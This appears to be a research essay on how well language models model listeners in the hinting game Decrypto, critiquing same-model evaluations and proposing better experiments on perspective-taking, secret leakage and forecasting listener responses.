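$$T(h) = \frac{\big(1-P_{\text{Eve}}(m \mid h)\big)^{\lambda}}{Z}$$

*Z* is the sum of the numerators over all hints. The speaker's expected utility is then

$$\mathbb{E}[U] = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[\log Z - D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, T) - H(Q)\Big]$$

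*D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *Q* departs from *T* and is zero when they are equal. *H*(*Q*) is the entropy of the speaker's own choices. The published formula has *Z* where it should have log *Z*. For example, if the eavesdropper catches one hint 20% of the time and another 50%, and λ is 1, a speaker with an exact model has an expected utility of −0.40. The published formula gives +0.63, but an average of logarithms of probabilities cannot be positive.

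From this formula, Lupu and colleagues conclude that utility is highest only if the speaker's estimate is exactly right for every hint. That would follow if the divergence were the only term that depended on *Q*, but the entropy depends on it as well. Together they make a cross-entropy:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, T) + H(Q) = -\sum_h Q(h) \log T(h)$$

To make this sum as small as possible, the speaker should put all its probability on the hint with the highest *T*, the one the eavesdropper is least likely to intercept. Copying *T* exactly is not the best choice unless all the hints are equally safe. The same two hints show the difference:

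| Speaker's estimate for the safer and riskier hint | Picks the safer hint | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 50% (exact) | 62% | −0.40 |
| 60% and 75% (both too high) | 62% | −0.40 |
| 5% and 95% (difference exaggerated) | 95% | −0.25 |
| 50% and 50% (no difference) | 50% | −0.46 |
| 50% and 20% (wrong way round) | 38% | −0.51 |

The speaker with the exaggerated estimate does best because its error makes it choose the safer hint more often. With an exact model and λ = 1, a speaker still picks the riskier hint 38% of the time. As λ grows, the speaker settles on the hint it believes is safest, so any estimate that ranks the right hint first works as well as an exact one.

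A wrong model can therefore do harm, but only when it leads the speaker to a worse choice. The speaker's job is easier than the published claim implies, because it only has to pick the safest of a few candidates and doesn't need the eavesdropper's probabilities to do so.

When the teammate might also fail to decode a hint, the speaker has to weigh that risk against the risk that the eavesdropper succeeds, so it needs to know roughly how large the risks are, not just which hint is safer. In the earlier example, "fusion" was the better hint for star. Suppose the speaker thought the eavesdropper would decode "galaxy" 45% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. It would still rank "fusion" as safer, but it would expect "galaxy" to have the higher utility and would lean towards the wrong hint.

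### Asking what one would guess oneself

These estimates are easier to make when the players are the same model. The speaker in Decrypto has the rules, the public record and its own new hints, which make up nearly all of the eavesdropper's prompt. With suitable tools, it could give this material to fresh copies of itself and count how many find the code. If the interception rate is near 50%, twenty runs would estimate it with a standard error of 11 percentage points, which is often precise enough to tell a safe hint from a dangerous one.

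The published benchmark has no such tool, so the speaker has to imagine the copy's answer while its own prompt contains the code and the keywords.

The teammate is easier to imagine than the eavesdropper because it also has the keywords. The speaker only has to ignore the code and ask which of the four words each hint suggests. But a speaker that already knows which keyword it means can easily overlook another that fits. For example, the Llama speaker gave "biology" as a hint for "cell" when "mother" was in the same list.

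To imagine the eavesdropper, the speaker must also set aside the keywords and their numbers, which give its hints their meaning. It must judge whether "fusion" seems related to "bass" to someone who doesn't know that both could point to jazz. The link seems obvious to a speaker that can see "jazz". People who know something overestimate how easily others could work it out, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge.

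The overestimate isn't always harmful. In the table above, the speaker whose estimates were both too high chose as well as the one with an exact model. But a speaker that expects the eavesdropper to decode every hint can't distinguish hints by how likely the eavesdropper is to decode them, so it will choose whichever hint suits the teammate best.

### Pink elephants

People find it hard to set aside private knowledge even when they are trying to protect it. In *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!*, Wardlow Lane, Groisman and Ferreira (2006) ran the hidden-square experiment, in which saying "the small square" reveals that the speaker can see a larger one. In half of the trials, they told speakers to conceal what the hidden object was, which made speakers refer to it more often.

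The leak was real but occasional. Although *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* describes such slips as very likely, the average rate was about 10% when the hidden object differed in size, and 0.9% when it didn't. These figures come from Kaland, Krahmer and Swerts (2011), in *Salient in the mind, salient in prosody*, who repeated the experiment with 42 Dutch-speaking students and added colours:

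| Situation | Speaker mentions size | Speaker mentions colour |
|---|---|---|
| Both players see both objects | 65% | 78% |
| Only the speaker sees the second object | 36% | 56% |
| The same, with an instruction to conceal it | 52% | 69% |

(The percentages cover only trials where the objects differed in that feature. They may be higher than in the original study because every picture in the new one contained a contrast in size or colour.)

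The instruction to conceal raised the rate for size by 16 percentage points and for colour by 13. Speakers also pronounced the revealing adjectives at a higher pitch, relative to the noun, than when both players could see everything. Other people who listened to the recordings heard those adjectives as more prominent.

Kaland and colleagues explain the effect with Daniel Wegner's theory of ironic processes. To avoid saying something, a person has to keep checking for it, and the checking keeps it in mind. Stronger motivation doesn't seem to help. In *Can you keep a secret?*, a 2012 psychology experiment, speakers were most likely to reveal confidential information when they were both told and paid not to, even though their partners could use it against them.

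Secrets also influence what language models write, though not in quite the same way. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, which is separate from the experiment with payments, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word and asked each for a story. A reader, by default the same model, then saw two stories and had to pick the one whose writer had been given a particular word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

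When the models weren't asked to keep the word secret, readers were right 97–100% of the time for four of the five main models and 78% for Claude Opus 4.6. Telling the models not to mention or hint at the word reduced this to 70–80% for Llama 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and made no difference for Opus. None of the stories contained the secret word, but one whose secret was "violin" featured "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". Unlike the human speakers, these models didn't leak more when told to keep the secret, but they still leaked it.

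A stronger instruction, to avoid every theme and image connected with the word, made most models overcorrect. When the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who throws plates and drives too fast. Readers tended to pick the wrong story. For GPT-5.4, they were right only 8.8% of the time, so a reader who knew to reverse its answers would have been right 91% of the time.

The same could happen to a Decrypto speaker who avoids the record too predictably. If the speaker never gives a musical hint for 2 after "bass", an eavesdropper with the same habits can learn to rule out 2 whenever it sees a musical hint. When readers had up to 20 guesses to name the secret outright, they succeeded in 45 of 210 trials under the weaker instruction and in only 2 of 210 under the stronger one. But Decrypto's eavesdropper has at most 24 codes to choose from, so the choice between two stories is the closer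 comparison.

Holtzman and West also compared copies of the writer with other readers. Opus picked the right DeepSeek story 87% of the time, while DeepSeek did so 78% of the time. With Llama's stories, DeepSeek was right 64% of the time and Llama 79%. A copy has no special advantage in reading its original's stories, and a stronger reader may do better.

### Decrypto's test of perspective-taking

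The experiment in which Lupu and colleagues asked the speaker to predict the eavesdropper's guess is a direct test of whether it can take the eavesdropper's place. The results they discuss are for Llama 3.1-70B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and OpenAI's o1 at high reasoning effort. (They also tried Llama 3.1-8B, which failed to understand the prompt.)

The eavesdropper intercepted on about 52% of turns, but every model except Llama 3.1-70B predicted an interception on nearly every turn, even the first, when the eavesdropper's chance is only 1 in 24.

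These predictions are weaker evidence than they look, because the prompt asks for a single guess rather than a probability. Suppose the eavesdropper has a 30% chance of giving the true code and a smaller chance of giving any other. The best single guess is then the true code, so a speaker with a perfect model of the eavesdropper would predict an interception. It could predict one on every turn after the first without being overconfident. On the first turn, all 24 codes are equally likely, so the true code is as good a guess as any other.

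The models' written reasoning is more damaging. As described earlier, Claude listed the secret keywords among the things the eavesdropper knew. In the trial where the prompt stated explicitly that the eavesdropper lacked them, o1 gave the hints "mound", "union" and "fabric". It reasoned that the eavesdropper might guess the concepts of hill, marriage and material, which is plausible. It then supposed that the eavesdropper would turn these into 1-4-3 "in some consistent numbering system", which assumes that the eavesdropper knows how the keywords are numbered.

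Accuracy is also a misleading score here. A speaker that always predicts the true code is right whenever the eavesdropper intercepts, so it scores about 52% without modelling anyone. Llama 3.1-70B had the lowest accuracy, although in the published example only its output reflected the fact that a first-turn guess must be random. Nobody can reliably predict a random guess, so recognising that the guess is random doesn't improve a speaker's accuracy. It would be fairer to score the speaker's estimate of the probability of an interception. On squared error, where lower is better, always forecasting 52% would score 0.25 and always forecasting certain interception would score 0.48.

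Lupu and colleagues see two failures in these predictions: the models misjudge the eavesdropper, and they don't consider its reaction when choosing hints. Ordinary play supports the second point. In one game, Llama 3.1-8B had already given "steed", "charger" and "mount" as hints for "horse", and one more interception would lose the game. Its next hint was "beast". In its written reasoning, it mentioned the old hints only to avoid repeating them, and never mentioned the eavesdropper.

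Lupu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models' training may be responsible, because it rewards definite answers to problems whose solutions a program can check. They haven't tested this. If they are right, a model might find it hard to conclude that the eavesdropper can only guess.

### Remembering what one didn't know

Two further tests adapt a classic experiment in which a child sees a Smarties tube, expects sweets and finds pencils. Young children often answer "pencils" when asked what they first thought was inside, or what another child would think.

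In Decrypto, the model plays the eavesdropper. It first guesses the four keywords from the public record. The experimenters then reveal the real keywords and ask one of two questions:

- What did you think the keywords were before the reveal? (This tests representational change, the ability to recognise that one's own view has changed.)
- What would a second eavesdropper, who hasn't seen them, think they are? (This tests understanding of false belief.)

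Lupu and colleagues count only turns where the model's original guess was wrong. The model passes weakly if it gives anything other than the real keywords, and strongly if it repeats its original guess.

Most models did well by the weak standard, with Llama 3.1-70B slightly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1. No model scored above 10% on either test by the strong standard.

Asking a model what a second eavesdropper would guess tests the self-simulation that same-model play seems to make easy. The second eavesdropper could be a copy of the model with the same prompt minus the reveal, and at temperature zero its answer should usually be the model's own first guess. The models almost never reproduced that guess, but the strong standard is harsh because it requires all four words to match. A model that first guessed "storm" and later recalled "tempest" would fail, even though it had set aside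 the revealed word, "thunder". The weak standard accepts any wrong list. The distance between the original guess and the recalled one would be more informative than either standard.

In the lay summary of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Lupu and colleagues compare the models' gaps to those of children under five. The comparison needs care because young children typically err by reporting the true contents of the tube, and most of the models avoided the equivalent mistake. The models resemble young children more closely in perspective-taking, where the models attributed their own knowledge to someone else.

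### Newer models

The scores of o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in these tests are a poor guide to what a current model would do as the speaker, because the two models date from 2024 and early 2025. The conference version still reports that reasoning models do significantly worse than their older counterparts, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, repeats the finding.

Evidence on later models comes from other tasks and is mixed. In 2026 Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, reported that GPT-5 outperformed the human group on a test in which a player has to give others particular beliefs through its actions, without persuading them in conversation. A Decrypto speaker does something similar when it picks "fusion" so that the eavesdropper will think of "bass". But a post on the forum LessWrong, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief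 tracking*, finds that people are still better at following who knows what as information spreads through a group.

Several models in *EnactToM* did substantially better at answering questions about what others believed than at completing tasks that depended on those beliefs. A newer speaker might therefore predict the eavesdropper's guess correctly when asked and still give "beast" for "horse".

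## How tests with one model on both sides mislead, and how to correct them

The result of a hinting game depends on the hints, the information each listener has, how well each listener interprets hints, and luck. When the same model plays every role, switching to a new model changes the speaker and both listeners at once, so a better score may not come from better hints. Some of the resulting errors make a speaker appear to model its listeners when it doesn't, and others hide that it does.

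| Cause | Speaker's apparent skill | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The key protects any hint | Too high | On Decrypto's first turn, the eavesdropper has a 1 in 24 chance almost whatever the speaker says |
| The copy is a weak eavesdropper | Too high | Qwen3 32B's Chameleon team won 11% of games against its own copy and 2% against GPT-5 |
| Random sampling separates the listeners | Too high | Only the teammate of two identical listeners may be right in up to 25% of rounds |
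| The teammate thinks like the speaker | Too high | Models that decode each other's hints do badly with human ones |
| The listeners have the same inputs | Too low | The expected decoding gap is zero for every speaker |
| The copy is a strong eavesdropper | Too low | DeepSeek-R1 intercepted nearly twice as many human hints as Llama 3.1-70B |
| Almost every game is a loss | Too low | GPT-5's Chameleon team found the chameleon in 64% of games and won none |

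### Hints from people

A teammate that expects the speaker to think as it does has an advantage when the speaker is a copy of the same model, but it may lose that advantage when the speaker is human. When Lupu and colleagues replayed ten games between human pairs, most models decoded the human hints badly.

Each model took the human teammate's place in one replay and the eavesdropper's in another, while the hints and the other listener's guesses stayed the same. Dividing the numbers of miscommunications and intercepts by the number of turns gives approximate success rates:

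| Model | Decodes with the keywords | Intercepts without them | Gap with this model as both listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81% | 22% | 59 points |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 15% | 52 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 24% | 42 points |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 60% | 12% | 48 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 56% | 17% | 39 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 33% | 9% | 24 points |
| ExploreToM-8B | 21% | 6% | 15 points |

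The original human teammates decoded about 84% of the hints, and only Claude came close. The human pairs' win rate of 40% fell to 17% with Claude as the teammate, to 7% with DeepSeek-R1, and to 3% or less with every other model. ExploreToM-8B, a version of Llama 3.1-8B with extra training on theory-of-mind problems, did worse than Llama 3.1-8B in both roles.

The last column shows the decoding gap an experimenter would find by using one model for both listeners. The speakers and their hints are the same in every row, but the gap ranges from 15 to 59 points. Anyone who used this gap to measure the speakers' skill would rate the same people almost four times as highly with Claude in both roles as with ExploreToM-8B.

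These rates are rough because they come from only ten games, and each replay stopped at the second miscommunication or intercept, so the results for weaker teammates come mostly from early hints. The human speakers had also been adjusting to their human partners and couldn't respond to a model's mistakes, so a model playing live might do somewhat better.

The human hints were probably also harder. No model intercepted more than about 24% of them, while eavesdroppers intercepted about 52% of turns in the perspective-taking experiment, where models gave the hints. The models may struggle with subtle hints from anyone. Giving the recorded hints to people who had never met the speakers would help separate these explanations. If these strangers also decoded about 84%, the original partners' success wouldn't have depended on knowing each other, and the models would lack something that people in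 general have.

Replacing the copy with another language model wouldn't have exposed this weakness, because language models miscommunicate with each other about as often as with their own copies. A test of how well a model adapts to unfamiliar partners needs to include some humans.

### When projection gives the right answer

*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured what a model gains by attributing its own preferences to someone else. Pairs of models negotiated over five issues, and each model had a private table showing how many points every outcome was worth. The researchers then gave the finished transcripts to a model that had not taken part and had its own private table, and asked it to name one negotiator's top priority.

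The reader named the right issue 66.6% of the time when its table matched the negotiator's, and 51.6% of the time when the researchers inverted its preferences, although the transcript was identical. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. A copy in a hinting game is in the same position as the reader with the matching table, because it can assume that the other player thinks as it does and usually be right.

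The same problem may affect another of their results. A model answering for one negotiator correctly predicted what the partner believed about that negotiator's priorities 72.5% of the time, although the partner's belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents follow the conversation better than the thinking behind it. But the same model answered every question for both negotiators, so it was predicting its own answer to a related question about the same transcript. The 72.5% may therefore partly measure the model's self-consistency.

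Agents trained for one game can depend even more on familiar partners. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Mirakhor (2026) trained Hanabi agents on recordings of earlier games. The agents scored well with partners like themselves, but their scores fell sharply with agents from other training runs. Hu and colleagues had found the same in agents that learned through self-play. Mirakhor's agents learned one group's conventions from recordings alone, even when the recordings contained several groups' conventions.

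Mirakhor's remedy was to sort the recorded games by style, train a specialist in each, and then train one agent to play well with all the specialists. This improved cross-play and needed less than a third as much training as some rival methods. The remedy is for small networks trained on a single game, and Mirakhor didn't test it on language models.

### One model writing both parts

The overstatement is greater when one instance writes both sides of a conversation. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, compared three ways of simulating two characters who have private goals and secrets:

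- A single instance knows everything about both characters and writes the whole conversation.
- Two instances take turns, and each knows only its own character's private information.
- Two instances take turns, but each can also see the other character's goals and secrets.

The researchers ran 450 conversations in each mode with GPT-3.5 and again with Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals. The single writer scored much higher than the two instances with separate information.

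The third mode, in which two instances could see each other's information, helps to explain why. In a task where two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common, these instances did about as well as the single writer, so the missing information accounts for most of the difference. The single writer seemed to guess the name almost at once because it had both lists of friends. On average, it mentioned the common friend about 13% of the way through the conversation, compared with 39% for the instances with separate information.

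In a second task, a buyer and a seller haggled over a price. Instances that could see the other side's information still didn't match the single writer, which could also make the two characters agree. The single writer's conversations ended in a deal 94% of the time, compared with 30% for the instances with separate information.

Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 conversations by a single writer and again tested it with separate information. It closed 93% of deals but was hardly better at finding common friends. It had learned to be agreeable and to suggest names early, but it lacked the information that had made the names correct in the training conversations.

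GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are now old, but *Resonant Minds* (Shangguan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o. It reports a goal score of 8.87 out of 10 for the single writer and 6.54 for instances with separate information. The single writer was worse at keeping secrets, with an average penalty of 2.33 points against 1.77. In one conversation, a character mentioned only "a personal situation" and the other replied, "Family comes first", though nobody had mentioned a family.

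A language model gave those scores, and the 22 human raters saw much less difference. They gave the single writer 3.82 out of 5 for achieving goals and the separate instances 3.76, and they rated the single writer slightly better at keeping secrets (3.49 to 3.41). The overstatement may therefore be smaller than it appears from the automatic scores, at least in the few kinds of scenario the raters saw.

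The usual Decrypto set-up avoids this leak because each player has a separate prompt. Zhou and colleagues also used separate instances of one model, which still did badly, so sharing weights didn't make up for missing information. The leak would return if an experimenter tried to save money by having one instance write the hints and then both listeners' guesses.

### Skill that the score conceals

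When neither listener has a private input, the expected decoding gap is zero for every speaker. An experimenter who sees no gap should therefore check whether the prompts gave either listener a private input before concluding that the speaker can't model its listeners.

Good hints can also score poorly when the eavesdropping copy is strong. In the replays of the human games, Llama 3.1-70B averaged 8.3 intercepts and DeepSeek-R1 made 15. The human pairs' win rate was 47% against Llama and 20% against DeepSeek-R1, even though the hints and the teammates' guesses were the same. Similarly, a new model might give much better hints than its predecessor and still get the same score in same-model play, because its copy is also better at intercepting.

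Win rates also make it hard to tell speakers apart when most games end in defeat. Suppose one speaker's hints have a 50% chance of being intercepted each turn, another's have a 70% chance, and the teammate never makes a mistake. To win, a pair has to get through eight turns with at most one intercept. The first pair does this in 3.5% of games and the second in 0.13%. In a test of 32 games, the second pair would have no wins 96% of the time, and the first pair would have none 32% of the time.

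Average game length would distinguish the two more easily, at 3.9 turns against 2.9. Lupu and colleagues prefer this measure for the same reason, since they found that the eavesdropper wins most games between language models. But length doesn't show why a game was lost, because a speaker that confuses its teammate can lose as quickly as one that reveals everything to the eavesdropper. The numbers of miscommunications and intercepts show which of these happened.

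Same-model play also combines two skills in one number. Mirakhor's thesis includes a benchmark based on Among Us, a game where impostors secretly kill crewmates, and the players meet to discuss who the impostors are and vote someone out. When one model plays both sides, its win rates as impostor and as crewmate must add up to 100%. If its impostors win 70% of the time, they may be good at lying, or its crewmates may be easy to fool.

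To separate these possibilities, Mirakhor had different models play each other and asked the players before and after each discussion whom they suspected. The thesis covers 21 models and more than 8,700 games. Across the 20 models in cross-play, a crewmate's rating based on wins was closely correlated with its skill at detecting impostors (*r* = 0.81). An impostor's rating was correlated more weakly with its skill at deceiving others (*r* = 0.22) and with how well it survived (*r* = 0.47).

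Mirakhor's conclusion that ratings based on wins miss deception entirely is too strong. With only 20 models, a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.60. The measure of deception also relies on the models' stated beliefs. Their stated probabilities were accurate on average, but they may not have voted accordingly.

### Who has the keywords, and who is listening

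To find out where a decoding gap comes from, an experimenter can collect one speaker's hints and give the same hints to different listeners. This makes it possible to vary who has the keywords and which model is the eavesdropper while the hints stay the same. Here is an example with invented numbers, where each row covers 2,000 turns:

| Who has the keywords | Eavesdropper | Teammate decodes | Eavesdropper decodes | Gap |
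|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate only | Copy of the teammate | 80% | 35% | 45 points |
| Both listeners | Copy of the teammate | 80% | 76% | 4 points |
| Neither listener | Copy of the teammate | 37% | 35% | 2 points |
| Teammate only | Stronger model | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| Both listeners | Stronger model | 80% | 92% | −12 points |
| Neither listener | Stronger model | 37% | 55% | −18 points |

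When both copies have the keywords, they have the same weights and the same information, so the gap between them should close. In this example it shrinks from 45 points to 4, so the keywords account for 41 points. The standard error is at most about 1.3 points, so the remaining gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It might come from differences in the prompts' wording, such as the published instruction to the teammate to double-check the order of its answer.

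A much larger remaining gap would suggest that the teammate has some other private input, such as notes from earlier games that the experimenter forgot to remove. The row where neither copy has the keywords shows how much the public record reveals, and its 2-point gap is small enough to be chance.

The original gap drops from 45 points to 25 with the stronger eavesdropper, although the speaker hasn't changed. Much of the drop is because the stronger model is 12 points better than the teammate when both have the keywords. Giving the stronger model the keywords still raises its success rate by 37 points. An experimenter who had tested only a copy of the teammate as the eavesdropper would have overestimated how safe the hints were.

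These comparisons show what the keywords and the listeners contribute, but not how the speaker chose its hints.

### What the speaker believes about the eavesdropper

To test listener modelling, the experimenter has to change what the speaker believes about the eavesdropper and see whether the hints change. Suppose the fourth keyword is "plane". The speaker hinted at it with "takeoff" on the first turn and "carpenter" on the second, because a plane is also a woodworking tool. The teammate has the full record, but the eavesdropper missed one turn, and the experimenter specifies which one in the speaker's prompt.

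The speaker now needs a third hint for "plane" and is considering "pilot", "shavings" and "geometry". In this invented example, the teammate decodes "pilot" and "shavings" 90% of the time and "geometry" 60% of the time. The eavesdropper decodes a hint 70% of the time if the hint resembles one it has seen, and 20% of the time otherwise.

An eavesdropper that saw only "takeoff" will probably recognise "pilot", so "shavings" is the best hint. For one that saw only "carpenter", the best hint is "pilot". The experimenter makes each turn the missing one equally often, and gives the speaker false information in half the games. Three speakers might behave as follows:

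| Speaker | Believes the eavesdropper saw "takeoff" | Believes it saw "carpenter" | Average gap with true information | With false information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | pilot | pilot | 45 points | 45 points |
| Habitually obscure | geometry | geometry | 40 points | 40 points |
| Models the eavesdropper | shavings | pilot | 70 points | 20 points |

The blunt and obscure speakers both have large gaps, but they ignore the information about the eavesdropper, so true information helps them no more than false information. Only the third speaker changes its hint. Its gap falls from 70 points to 20 when the information is false, which shows that its success depended on what it believed about the eavesdropper.

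Which of the two turns the eavesdropper misses changes what information it has, but not how much. Comparing an eavesdropper that had seen everything with one that had seen nothing would be less useful, because a speaker might become more obscure whenever the eavesdropper seemed dangerous, without working out which hints the eavesdropper would understand.

A speaker might also avoid words related to whatever its prompt describes as seen. An experimenter can check for this by letting the eavesdropper see both turns and varying which one the teammate missed. The teammate has the keywords and doesn't need the record, so the hint shouldn't depend on which turn it missed. If the hint does change, the speaker is probably reacting to the words in the prompt.

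The experimenter can observe whether the hint changes before either listener guesses, so this measure doesn't depend on how strong the eavesdropper is or how the random draws fall. If the experimenter secretly gave the eavesdropper the keywords, the decoding gap would close, but a speaker that modelled its listeners would still switch between "pilot" and "shavings". Real hints are open-ended, so someone who doesn't know what the speaker believed would have to sort them by the aspect of the keyword they refer to.

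The experiment with shared stories comes close to this test, since GPT-5 used the stories far more often when its prompt said that its partner had them. But that prompt also suggested giving clues that only the partner would understand, so GPT-5 may have been following the suggestion.

### Choosing a word your partner will also choose

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) varies what players know about each other in a cooperative game. Two players, each with a profession, see the same four words and try to pick the same one without communicating. A choice that each player can expect the other to make is called a Schelling point.

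Suppose a baker and a sailor see the words "bread", "anchor", "salt" and "house". If they know each other's professions, "salt" is a sensible choice because it suits both. If only the baker knows the other's profession, the baker should choose "anchor", since the sailor has no reason to think of bread or salt. If neither knows, "house" is best because it is neutral. The baker's best answer is different in each case, so a player who always chooses the same word will be right in at most one of the three.

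Fourteen models each played 90 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time, whether both players knew each other's professions or only one did. When only one player knew, most other models agreed on the expected word in only about 20–30% of games. Usually, the player who knew both professions erred by choosing its own word or the shared one, without accounting for its partner's inability to do the same.

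When neither player knew the other's profession, most models almost always failed unless the prompt told them to think about the other player's identity and knowledge. Even with this help, most succeeded in only 10–30% of games. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without this help. Players tended to choose words related to their own profession, as if the other player knew it.

The total of 1,260 games implies that each model played with a copy of itself, so some matches might come from shared habits. Rocca and colleagues guard against this by counting matches on the expected word separately from accidental matches on other words.

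Gemini 3.1 Pro's high scores need more caution because it also wrote the scenarios, and a word it considered suitable for both professions when writing would naturally seem suitable when it played. Each combination of condition and prompt also had only ten games per model, so a difference of 10 percentage points is a single game. The results don't show how these models would treat an eavesdropper, because a model may be able to allow for a partner's ignorance but not exploit an opponent's.

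### Using information and inferring it

If a speaker changes its hints when its prompt describes what the eavesdropper knows, it has shown that it can use that information. In an ordinary game, it would first have to infer that information, for example from the eavesdropper's earlier guesses. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) separates these two abilities using a repeated game of hide-and-seek.

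A hider and a seeker each choose one of two places every round. The seeker wins if they choose the same place, and otherwise the hider wins. The opponents are computer programs that form explicit beliefs about what the other player will do next, so the researchers know exactly what each opponent believes. The researchers stopped recorded games at 54 points and gave GPT-5.4 one of three versions of the opponent's belief: GPT-5.4's own estimate, the true belief, or a belief taken from a different game.

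GPT-5.4 chose the best action 36 times out of 54 (66.7%) with its own estimate and 52 times (96.3%) with the true belief. It also chose better with the true belief than with a belief from a different game, so the belief's content mattered, not just the presence of an extra number in the prompt.

GPT-5.4 was much worse at estimating the opponent's belief itself. In a separate test with 216 decisions, its estimates had an average squared error of 0.027, while always answering 50% would have given an error of 0.013. Asking GPT-5.4 to state the opponent's belief before predicting its action made no reliable difference to the prediction.

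Good play didn't require accurate estimates of opponents' beliefs. Xie and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves. It then played better in both roles against one of the more sophisticated opponents, but its estimates of opponents' beliefs were still worse than always answering 50%. With only two possible actions, a player can often choose correctly with a poor estimate if it is on the right side of 50%.

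The 54 decisions came from only six games, and the opponents couldn't react to GPT-5.4's choices. Using the true belief may also have been easy. If a hider expects the seeker to choose the first place, it will probably choose the second, so a seeker that knows this needs only a simple rule. A Decrypto speaker must also find a suitable word.

The "takeoff" and "carpenter" experiment could include a similar comparison. In one version, the prompt would state which turn the eavesdropper missed. In the other, the speaker would have to infer this from the eavesdropper's guesses on other turns. If the speaker changed its hints only in the first version, that would show that it can use information about its listeners when given it but can't infer it from their guesses.

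### Forecasts that the speaker can get wrong

Even a speaker that changes its hints in the right direction may misjudge how well they will work. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) ask how often researchers check an AI system's forecast of how a person will respond to a particular action. They reviewed 113 works and were able to classify the main evaluation in 106:

| What the main evaluation tested | Works |
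|---|---|
| What another agent currently thinks or feels | 25 |
| Whether the system achieved its goal | 40 |
| What followed actions in recorded data | 32 |
| How a real person responded to an action chosen by the system or the experimenter | 9 |

Only two of the last nine also scored a forecast of the person's response, one in tutoring and one in robotics. Jiang and Wang checked every experiment in the 25 works on language models and found none that did so. The review may have missed relevant studies, since both cases turned up only in a later search for such cases. One author, who knew the hypothesis, did most of the classifying, although a second author independently picked out the same two cases.

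They propose an experiment in negotiation that would also work for hints. The speaker writes two hints for the same code and estimates each listener's chance of decoding each one. A coin toss then decides which hint the listeners receive, and the experimenter compares the forecasts with the results. For a forecast *p* and an outcome *Y*, which is 1 if the listener decodes the hint and 0 otherwise, the score is

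$$(p - Y)^2$$

Lower scores are better. The coin toss matters because speakers normally give only the hints they prefer, so a record of ordinary games can't show whether the rejected hints would have worked better.

A speaker that forecasts well should beat both a predictor that knows the game so far but hasn't seen the hint and one that has seen the hint but not the game. Beating the first shows that the speaker can tell safer hints from riskier ones, and beating the second shows that it uses what has happened in this game. Scoring probabilities also avoids the drawback of Decrypto's perspective-taking test, which asks for a single guess.

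Some of these games should use people as listeners, because a speaker may predict its own copies' guesses accurately just by working out what it would guess itself. However, accurate predictions don't guarantee good choices. In the tutoring study, a model's predictions of students' responses improved, but the teaching strategy that the researchers selected using those predictions performed worse.
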